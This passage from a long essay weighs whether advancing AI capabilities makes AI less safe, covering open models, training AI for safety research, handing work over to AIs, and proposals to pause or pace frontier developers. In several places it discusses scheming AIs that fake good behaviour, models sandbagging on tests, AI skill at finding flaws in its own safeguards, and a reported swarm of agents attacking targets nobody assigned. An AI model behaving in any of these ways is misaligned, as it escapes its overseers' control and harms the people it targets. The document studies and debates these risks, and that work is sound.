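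Something like that happened in the summer of 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that for more than two months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released fast, cheap models but no flagships. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The American companies showed no sign of slowing down, which suggests that they were mostly racing each other. But a flagship usually takes more than two months to develop, and Kimi K3 may itself have alarmed them.

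The leaders are close together. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Gemini 4 Argon not far behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If OpenAI spent an extra four months on testing, it would lose its place to Anthropic or Google regardless of what Moonshot did. Moonshot's progress would matter much more if all three companies agreed to wait. Moonshot may also be closer to the frontier than the usual lags suggest, since Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites another index that ranked the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Opus 5.5.

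Open models also put pressure on prices. Moonshot charges half what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which costs collapse once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In such a market, the leaders have a strong reason to hurry, because they can charge high prices only for what open models can't yet do. But they also have less money to spend on development, although closed rivals may account for most of the price cuts that held back Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026. It is hard to tell from this whether open models speed up or slow down progress at the frontier.

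There is clearer evidence that trailing open models weaken the case for restricting dangerous models. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that limiting access to Anthropic's best hacking model no longer made much sense. That was premature, because the best open model AISI had tested by July was level with closed models from the previous November to February, and no open model matched Mythos 5 until the autumn. Until then, the restrictions gave defenders time. But Uren's argument gets stronger as the lag shrinks, and it will appeal to a company that is losing sales by restricting its model.

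### What open models are good for

A good deal of safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can't use a chat window to trace how a model arrives at an answer, or to retrain it and see whether its safeguards survive. AISI warns about the risks of open models and also uses them for some of its own safety research.

Defenders also need open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the leading American models declined to help. A closed model's safeguards may block requests to investigate an attack because they can look very much like requests to plan one. Z.ai also offers to use its models to scan open-source software for bugs, which could help volunteer projects that have no security staff.

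Low prices make such work affordable. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An organisation can also run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. No supplier can then change the model or take it away. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, so a European bank that had relied on it to test its defences would have had to replace it.

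The broadest argument for open models is that they keep power from becoming too concentrated. If three companies control all the most capable systems, they and their government can decide who can use them and on what terms. Pilz and colleagues describe how early leaders can entrench themselves through economies of scale and by tying customers to their other products, even after their models stop being much better. Good open models give everyone else an alternative. Anyone who fears that a small group will use AI to dominate the rest of the world has reason to count this as a large safety benefit.

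Most of these benefits depend on access to abilities that already exist. Researchers can learn much from existing open models, and need a new one mainly to study behaviour that appears only in stronger systems. Even then, a closed developer could give selected researchers supervised access to its weights. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that would comply with its requests, rather than a more capable one, and a scheme for verifying defenders could have provided that. Low prices mostly require making last year's abilities cheaper. This carries some risk, since attackers pay less too, but it doesn't give anyone an ability that the public didn't already have.

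The argument about power, by contrast, depends on developers like Moonshot continuing to catch up, because an open model that falls years behind is no check on anyone. Each time they catch up, more people gain abilities that a few companies had been able to supervise. Delaying the release of the weights by a few months would preserve much of the benefit in ordinary times, when the leaders' advantage is modest, but much less if a few months' lead ever became enough to dominate everyone else, which is what people who make this argument fear most.

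## Training models to be better at safety research

Some safety researchers propose deliberately making AI better at the particular skills their field needs, such as judging arguments that nobody can test. Christiano's team made chatbots more useful as a side effect, and Cal AI and Moonshot were trying to win customers. These researchers intend the capability gain itself to reduce risk, which makes their proposals the hardest test of the claim that advancing AI capabilities in general makes AI less safe.

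### Handing over the work early

The most detailed plan is *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Deferring means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing the strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that competition will make this increasingly hard to avoid, and they recommend deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires.

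Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, meaning to fake good behaviour while pursuing their own aims. People can also check these AIs' work more easily and have a better chance of stopping them. An AI no cleverer than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times faster, which matters because the people in charge may have very little time. One argument for an early handover supposes that a rival is three months from an explosive speed-up in AI progress, and that safe development needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual work. Finishing that work in three months would require working 100 to 500 times faster than people do.

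Companies train models hardest on tasks with quick, checkable results, so a model could become superhuman at programming while still judging poorly whether a safety plan would work. Its developer would then have to keep raising its general capabilities until its judgement was good enough, and by then the model might be too dangerous to trust. If researchers could improve judgement separately, the developer could hand over safety research sooner, to a weaker model.

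Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models on forecasting and on games with uncertain rules, because a computer can score both. They also suggest collecting large amounts of data from human experts. Developers could then test which kinds of training carry over to safety work. For example, they could have an AI try to reproduce unpublished findings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that it had never seen.

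The plan says that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. Making AIs more useful across the board would clearly speed up progress, so the plan reserves that for late emergencies. It says that the risks of deferring to AIs in a rush are huge and that buying more time would be much better. It estimates that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with perhaps a month's lead, assuming the initial handover has gone well. Redwood Research also worries that an AI good enough for the job might have to learn as efficiently as a human expert. Such an AI could quickly become far superhuman by training on more experience than any person gets in a lifetime.

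### AI that would recommend a pause

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, hopes that an AI with enough strategic sense might realise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, because neither it nor anyone else is good enough at alignment or philosophy. It might then help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously wanted to improve AI's philosophical ability so that aligned AIs could help align the next generation, but he now thinks that may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gives little feedback, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and it builds on simpler planning skills that are easier to train.

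Other writers have proposed that AIs should refuse to do capabilities research. Dai doubts this would last, because a company would treat refusal as a fault and train it away. He wants AIs to persuade and advise people instead. His approach suits someone who trusts AIs of roughly human ability but fears the AIs that come after them. He warns that if the human-level AIs are misaligned, being better at strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

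One reader replied that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. An AI that merely agreed with them would add little, but an AI could help if governments trusted its advice more than that of rival experts, or if it found an agreement that suited everyone. Another suggestion is to build tools that help groups of people think better about strategy, which might be less risky than giving that skill to an AI that acts by itself.

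Companies may not want such advice either. Redwood Research points out that an AI with good judgement might tell a company's staff that the company had been very reckless, which gives the company a reason to train that judgement out. A critic of both proposals adds that companies will have the best models and the most chips, so AI that is good at lobbying would mostly serve the positions they already hold. The reply was that training should make AI better at assessing whether a pause is needed, which favours whoever is right. That works only if the people with the best models ask them whether a pause is needed and accept the answer.

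### Measuring and training judgement

A Redwood team has worked with Anthropic to measure these skills. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where evidence is scarce, nobody can practically check the answer, and people have to rely on argument. Their index combines three tests. In the main one, LMCA, which counts for 60% of the index, a model rates objections to 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and its ratings are compared with those of experts. The second test checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about situations in which somebody has accurately predicted what the model will do.

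Experts don't fully agree, so a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two tests, which count for 20% each, the highest realistic overall score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

The results support both sides of the dispute. Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model that beat the company's other models on many tests but not on LMCA, so conceptual reasoning doesn't simply follow general ability. However, scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA about a year after their report. If ordinary training produces most of that improvement, outsiders can only bring it forward by some months, which limits both the benefit and the harm of their work.

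One experiment shows that outsiders can easily improve a model's judgement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on experts' ratings from LMCA. The researchers split the data in five different ways and tested the model on arguments it had not seen. It improved on every split and closed about half of the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

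Most of the gain came from recognising bad arguments. In one of the five tests, the original model scored 29% of the worthless arguments written by other AI models, and 10% of those written by people, at least 0.9 out of 1. After training, it scored none of them that high. It kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments, which suggests it had not simply learned to distrust the fluent style of AI writing. Results in Mandarin were mixed, and in two of the five tests the trained model did worse than the original. In one follow-up, four times as much training cut its error in both languages to about half that of the original model.

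This shows that a few hundred rated arguments can make a model a better critic. It doesn't show that the model can produce better arguments, and the researchers expect problems if they use the critic to train another model, because that model could learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses. They also didn't check whether the training improved the critic's mathematics, programming or AI research, and the dispute depends largely on that.

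### Whether the gains stay where they are wanted

The critic's main objection is that the same weaknesses hold models back in both safety and capabilities research. Inventing a new model design, like alignment research, requires choosing a promising direction before any experiment can confirm it. Techniques also spread from one use to another. Step-by-step prompting looked harmless before it led to reasoning models, and training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. A company that saw a method work on philosophy could try it on anything else, perhaps from only a rough description.

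*Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, accepts that many skills relevant to safety research (such as coding and some kinds of forecasting) also cause AI risk, and that companies work on them anyway. The project therefore focuses on skills that ordinary training neglects or damages, for example by rewarding flattery. Chi Nguyen, who works on the same project, expects conceptual reasoning to help safety more than ordinary capabilities research does.

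The critic thinks defenders of the work contradict themselves. They say outsiders can improve conceptual reasoning a great deal because companies neglect it, but when asked about side effects, they say companies spend so much on the frontier that outsiders can hardly affect it. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning and AI research depend on the same skills.

One of the researchers behind the decision theory questions replied that the statements are compatible if much of the missing skill is narrow. The researcher gave the example of Ainu, a language from northern Japan with very few living speakers. Suppose an Ainu speaker wants AI models to speak the language well enough to debate ethics or present a mathematical proof. The speaker could improve the models' Ainu enormously by supplying the right data. Debating ethics in Ainu takes nearly all the same skills as debating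 it in English, but the models already have those skills, and their English would not improve.

Philosophy might be similar. While working on the questions, the researcher's team saw older Claude models conclude that one action was better than another because zero is greater than one. The researcher didn't remember the models making such mistakes in other subjects that use mathematics. The models already knew the arithmetic and only had to learn to use it in decision theory.

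The Ainu example rebuts the charge of contradiction. It is weaker evidence of how far training in philosophy would transfer to other skills, because a language's words and grammar are specific to it, while the ability to spot a bad argument is useful almost everywhere. The arithmetic mistake is a closer comparison, but it shows a mathematical skill failing to transfer to philosophy, and the critic fears transfer in the other direction.

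There is some evidence against large transfer. According to the same researcher, people who work on capabilities often say that a philosophy dataset is too far from what customers do to help much. They regard step-by-step reasoning as an exception, and the researcher believes training models to follow instructions is another. Companies can also make models inventive at AI research by having them try an experiment an enormous number of times and rewarding the rare attempt that works, however odd the idea. Philosophers' ratings would be a poor substitute for that, though they might help with choosing a research direction, since a direction takes much longer to check.

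Both of the exceptions are methods, so supplying data should be safer than inventing a way to train. For example, researchers could record philosophers' discussions, or write questions and marking instructions for existing methods. The Qwen experiment mostly supplied data. It used ordinary fine-tuning, which any company could already do, so publishing it revealed much less than the discovery of step-by-step prompting did. The critic said that examples of narrow skills improving without a more general method behind them would be persuasive. The Qwen experiment may be one, but somebody would first have to test the trained model in other subjects.

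The researcher considered a different side effect more serious. Some skills would help an AI seize power but have little commercial value, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. Companies don't train for these skills much, so a small outside project could make AI much better at them. The strategic skill Dai wants is closer to these dangerous skills than skill at judging ethical arguments is. Training neglected skills can have a larger effect than repeating what companies do, so a project that does this can do more good, but its mistakes can also do more harm.

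### Lost time and untrustworthy helpers

Even a small acceleration hurts people whose work needs calendar time. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method, and developing ways to verify how countries use their chips. Staff trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from an AI six months more advanced, but having six fewer months would make their work harder.

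Defenders answer that models that are better at research increase the amount of safety work done before it is too late. Suppose better judgement makes safety research 10% faster during the last year before superintelligence. That adds about five weeks of research, so the training is worthwhile unless it brings superintelligence forward by more than five weeks. If half of all safety progress comes from work that AI can't speed up, the limit falls to about two and a half weeks. Christiano estimated the speedup from ChatGPT as a whole at one to four weeks, and training on a set of rated arguments is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect.

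It is also unlikely to make all safety research 10% faster. With a 1% improvement and the same split, bringing superintelligence forward by two days would cancel the benefit. The training still looks like a reasonable bet on these numbers, because a narrow dataset should speed up the field it was made for much more than it speeds up AI progress as a whole. A general technique looks like a bad bet, since companies would use it on everything.

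The critic's other objection is about trust. Today's models flatter people, are sometimes dishonest and depart from the character their developers intended. The critic argues that more capable models will probably be good at safety research anyway, but nobody knows how to make them reliable enough to take over alignment research, so it would be better to work on reliability directly, for example by stopping models from recognising when they are being tested.

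The objection is too pessimistic about work that people still supervise. The researcher who replied pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, even though neither is perfectly aligned. The objection is stronger for a full handover. Redwood Research mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately. On the default path, it expects somewhat more of the risk to come from AIs that lack the necessary alignment, wisdom or skill than from AIs that scheme. But if a developer tries hard, acts sensibly and has months to spare, it expects most of the remaining risk to come from scheming. Better judgement could therefore remove much of the danger from a careless handover but would do little to make a careful one safer.

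The alternatives have side effects too. Experiments on alignment training teach companies how training works, and a model that cheats less on its tasks is easier to sell. The critic acknowledges this, and argues that improving conceptual reasoning is an unnecessary risk when other projects look as promising, without claiming to know that it does net harm. Choosing between the projects requires estimating both their benefits and their side effects, and nobody in the exchange estimated either.

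### Advancing the safer kind of AI

A broader argument would justify capabilities work even at the frontier. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* addresses people who think large language models are unusually easy to align. If the first superintelligence might be either a language model or something else, these people could reduce risk by helping language models reach superintelligence first.

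Let p be the chance that a language model is first, d the chance of disaster if it is, and e the chance of disaster if another kind of AI is first. The total risk is

p·d + (1 − p)·e

The post imagines a genius who can change any one of these chances by a tenth of its value. If p = 50%, d = 20% and e = 75%, the total risk is 47.5%. Safety research on language models would lower d to 18% and the total by 1 percentage point. Capabilities research on language models would raise p to 55% and lower the total by 2.75 points. Safety research on the other kinds of AI would lower e to 67.5% and the total by 3.75 points. The post gets the same ranking, but says nobody should take the exact figures seriously.

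The ranking changes easily. In the table, each project still reduces its target by a tenth, whether that is the danger from language models, the chance that another kind of AI comes first, or the danger from other kinds of AI.

| Assumptions | Safer language models | Faster language models | Safer AI of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, d = 20%, e = 75% | 1.0 points less risk | 2.75 | 3.75 |
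| Other kinds less dangerous (e = 30%) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Language models very likely first (p = 90%) | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If language models and the alternatives are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, speeding up language models is better than making them safer only if the alternatives are more than twice as dangerous. If language models are already very likely to be first, speeding them up can do little to raise those odds. The post notes that many people are already trying to build superintelligence this way, so one more person may change the odds by much less than a tenth.

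The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose safety research reduces both d and e by roughly a tenth each year, as in the illustrative model used earlier. In the first row of the table, capabilities work would then lose its whole advantage of 2.75 points if it brought superintelligence forward by about seven months. An effort large enough to change which kind of AI comes first could easily speed things up that much. So the argument is logically sound, but its conclusion holds only if one kind of AI is much safer than the other, the race between them is close, and the work brings superintelligence forward very little.

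### When caution stops useful work

Some people think the worry about side effects has become harmful. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that almost any activity can count as speeding up AI, and that people who care about the risk have become afraid to do anything. It objects to worried individuals avoiding AI jobs, dropping research topics or keeping results secret, but not to government bans or agreements between companies.

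If everyone who fears AI leaves the leading companies, those companies will still exist, but fewer of their staff will want to hire alignment researchers or read their work. The public will also hear less about the danger. The essay argues that a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction had a large effect because its first signatories were leading AI scientists, who had earned their authority by advancing capabilities. Governments are unlikely to order a pause if all the recognised experts say there is nothing to fear.

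Secrecy slows safety research too. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. The essay quotes a later admission that the institute had been "overly cautious" even when talking with other alignment researchers. It had little evidence for its fear that its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and help with capabilities.

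The essay doesn't estimate how much time this caution gains, but Christiano's estimate that safety research speeds up the field by less than 1% gives a rough idea. Even if secrecy prevented all of that acceleration, it would do more harm than good if it slowed safety research by more than about 1%. It probably slows it by much more than that, because researchers can't talk freely to each other.

But a few ideas may be far more dangerous than average. In a reply to the essay, one alignment researcher agreed that the downsides were real but wanted people to judge each case separately. Someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep checking whether they are doing so, and whether their colleagues are changing their mind instead. The essayist thought most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines. The researcher considered this confused, because timelines are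 one of the things that affect safety.

The reply also describes a kind of idea that is better kept private. Suppose a researcher has a theory about how to build AGI that, if true, others are bound to discover on the way there. The researcher can keep working on it privately and wait until someone else publishes the theory before publishing the alignment work that depends on it. Christiano defended RLHF on the same premise, that others would get there anyway. The premise supports silence equally well, because little is lost by delaying the release of an idea that is certain to come out. The choice depends on whether other safety researchers could use the idea in the meantime.

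## Pausing or pacing only the most powerful systems

The best-known proposals to slow AI would not affect calorie counters, tumour detectors or most university research. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the labs didn't agree to one quickly. The letter says, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time writing shared safety rules and making existing systems safer, easier to interpret and more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a general capability, so on their view the letter asked for more capabilities work on existing systems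 during a pause in training more powerful ones.

The labs kept training. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. It asks for a ban only on superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

By July 2026, some employees of frontier AI companies also wanted the option of slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without halting development. The employees thought no company or country would slow down alone because the competition is too intense. John Schulman, whose team's work at OpenAI led to ChatGPT,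 hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

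His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

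In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block them. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve the next one. Companies could not pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, notes that these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lawfare, a legal publication, observes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies behind the frontier.

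### Four ways to slow the leaders

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes four ways the American government could slow its own AI companies (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group spent most of a week on the options and calls them tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary halt to all improvement in frontier models, including those a company keeps for its own use. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for inference (running finished models for customers). Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The halt would not apply outside the leading companies. Universities could keep publishing better methods, trailing developers could keep training models, and app makers would probably get cheaper access because the leaders would have far more capacity to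 sell.

A more lasting rule would make each company use at least 70% of its computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective capabilities share is about 10%. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the research, so they would not need to decide whether it counts as safety research. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which makes them less useful. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions and would start with a safety share of about 5%.

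It is hard to say how much this would slow companies down. If a company now spends half its computing on capabilities, the rule would cut its effective share to a fifth of the current level. If progress is proportional to computing, the company would then advance at 20% of its old speed. If computing has the same diminishing returns that Christiano's guess implies for researchers, it would advance at 62%. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares as it goes, which would help as long as companies can't make their models underperform on the tests.

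This rule would actively help some non-frontier work. Trailing developers could use any capability gains that the leaders had to publish, and product companies would benefit from the 70%. Under a similar idea from the think tank IFP, companies that cross a danger threshold in automated AI research would have an incentive to move computing and talent to inference and new applications. While the rule lasts, a company can spend only a twentieth of any extra computing on capabilities, so products would do less to advance the frontier than they do now. This partly answers the objection, from someone who holds the general claim, that products pay for the next model.

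Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This restricts fast progress more than slow progress. If capabilities advanced three times as fast as before, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind the newest one as a 27-month-old model used to be. The rule also delays the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or to train their successors to share their aims. However, a company could release a model to the public before the nine months were up, and unless the rule also covered customers, a start-up could then rent it to do AI research that its maker was still forbidden to do.

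Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule, if a government could run it well, would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with full access would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set figure. It could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would benefit from choosing a safer but less efficient design. In their example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all programming to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose regulation could cut that chance to about 40%, which they translate into a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

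Those numbers are consistent with each other only if nobody slows down. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months accumulate a 42% chance of disaster. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a 60% chance, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6%. These risks are all far higher than society accepts elsewhere. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

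The companies would also press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Smaller developers would have no assessor at all. Even at the leading companies, an assessor might miss the risk that someone else steals a model or copies it by distillation (training another model on its outputs).

Lifland and colleagues all favour aggressive pacing once a company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about how valuable it would be to start pacing today.

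### What companies and Congress have done

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments that the company may not keep.

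Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and about a twentieth of the nine months in the AI Futures proposal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits add up to 84 days. Even that total overstates the slowdown, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. If waiting slows them by a third, six waits set them back 28 days. The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, but it slows Anthropic much more than it slows the frontier, since OpenAI and Google can carry on training.

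Häggström thinks the leading companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position its supporters call SURA. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so the two disagree partly about how dangerous the present course is. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks a leader can pull its rivals towards safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence does not justify the speedup, because he finds even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate and because a company in second place can also set an example.

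The White House has asked for supervision of frontier AI but has not asked companies to slow its development. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the arrangement. The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December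 31 to hire outside auditors.

Proposals in Congress go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that three Senate proposals had no timetable for a vote: Kennedy's kill switch, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more detailed proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act has no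 binding safety standards.

None of these bills has become law, and none would apply to ordinary AI work. When the first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, a sponsor praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### What builds up during a pause

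In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. One of her reasons was overhang, meaning that chips and better methods would keep accumulating during a pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on how much progress in chips and methods continues during it. If a pause lasts P months and a fraction f of the usual progress continues, the frontier jumps by f × P months' worth of progress when the pause ends, and later advances arrive (1 − f) × P months late. If f is two-thirds, a six-month pause produces a four-month jump and delays later advances by only two months.

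Nobody knows f, but it would be well above zero for a pause that covered only frontier training. Companies such as Anthropic would presumably still receive much of the computing power they have already committed to buy. Research on methods would slow, since the leading companies do much of it and need their chips for experiments, but the universities and smaller companies that the proposals exempt would continue their work. The jump at the end of a pause would be larger if the pause allowed more non-frontier work to continue.

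The jump matters more if the pause comes late. In the earlier example, capability rises by one point a year and AI becomes dangerous at ten. Suppose a two-year halt builds up one point of overhang. If the halt begins at six points, the next model reaches seven, and researchers still have three years before AI becomes dangerous. If it begins at 9.5, researchers get two years with almost dangerous models, the most useful ones to study, but the next model reaches 10.5 and is already dangerous.

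Supporters of a pause replied that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made. They wanted a halt while governments set up permanent rules that would require developers to get permission for each stronger model. Belrose answered that a halt doesn't guarantee permanent rules will follow. She was right that a temporary measure has to be judged partly by what happens if nothing replaces it. Lifland and colleagues similarly worry that if an international agreement collapsed, unused computing would be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff. They think this risk matters less for rules in one country, which would probably last about a year at most. Overhang is thus a weak argument against having a limit, though it is a good reason to raise the limit in small steps.

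Belrose also thought safety research would suffer without stronger models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They mostly worked on theory and argued about philosophy, which Belrose thinks achieved very little. She expected research to stall again during a pause. But researchers would still have had GPT-4 during a pause in 2023, so they would have been much better off than they were in 2019. One reader objected that the failure of the older theories doesn't show that newer methods work, since training a chatbot to be polite may change only the character it plays.

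Amodei partly agrees with Belrose about 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in continuing development in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge of that year. But his argument for slowing down now goes against that interest, and it fits Bostrom's assumption that researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

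Belrose's most fundamental objection is to a global pause that works. In the discussion of her essay, she estimated a 30 to 40% chance that such a pause would lead to tyranny, because she thought a world government would probably have to enforce it. She estimated a 1 to 2% risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. If those estimates are right, a global pause is obviously a bad idea, but we can infer little from them about a government that slows only its own companies.

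### The cost of delay

A pause also postpones whatever good the stronger systems would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where waiting is also dangerous.

At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, delaying superintelligence by six months would mean about 31 million more deaths, or 0.4% of the world's population, if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.4 percentage points. In the illustrative model used earlier, with superintelligence otherwise five years away, six more months of safety work lowers that chance by 0.3 points if the initial risk is 10%, and by 1.5 points if it is 50%.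 By this measure, the pause is clearly worthwhile at an initial risk of 50% but falls slightly short at 10%.

The comparison favors haste, because no technology would end all these deaths on the day it arrived. One critic of Bostrom's paper also pointed out that the simple calculation behind his 97% threshold would equally justify a trade that most people would refuse with horror, in which 97% of people certainly die and the rest live very long lives.

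These figures also overstate what a frontier pause would lose, because people could keep using the AI they already have. Swedish hospitals could still screen for breast cancer with AI, and scientists could still use existing models to look for drugs. If AI behind the frontier could eventually provide a quarter of the medical benefit, a frontier pause would lose only the other three-quarters. Slowing the whole field would also put that quarter at risk, while doing much less to reduce the danger from superintelligence. This is the best reason to accept the frontier claim and reject the general one.

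Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and some supporters of restraint agree that the outcome depends on the details. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts to restrain capabilities, but accepts that the trade-offs could make a particular measure a bad idea even when the risk of misalignment is serious. It also rejects the idea that safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for restraint.

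### When followers slow down too

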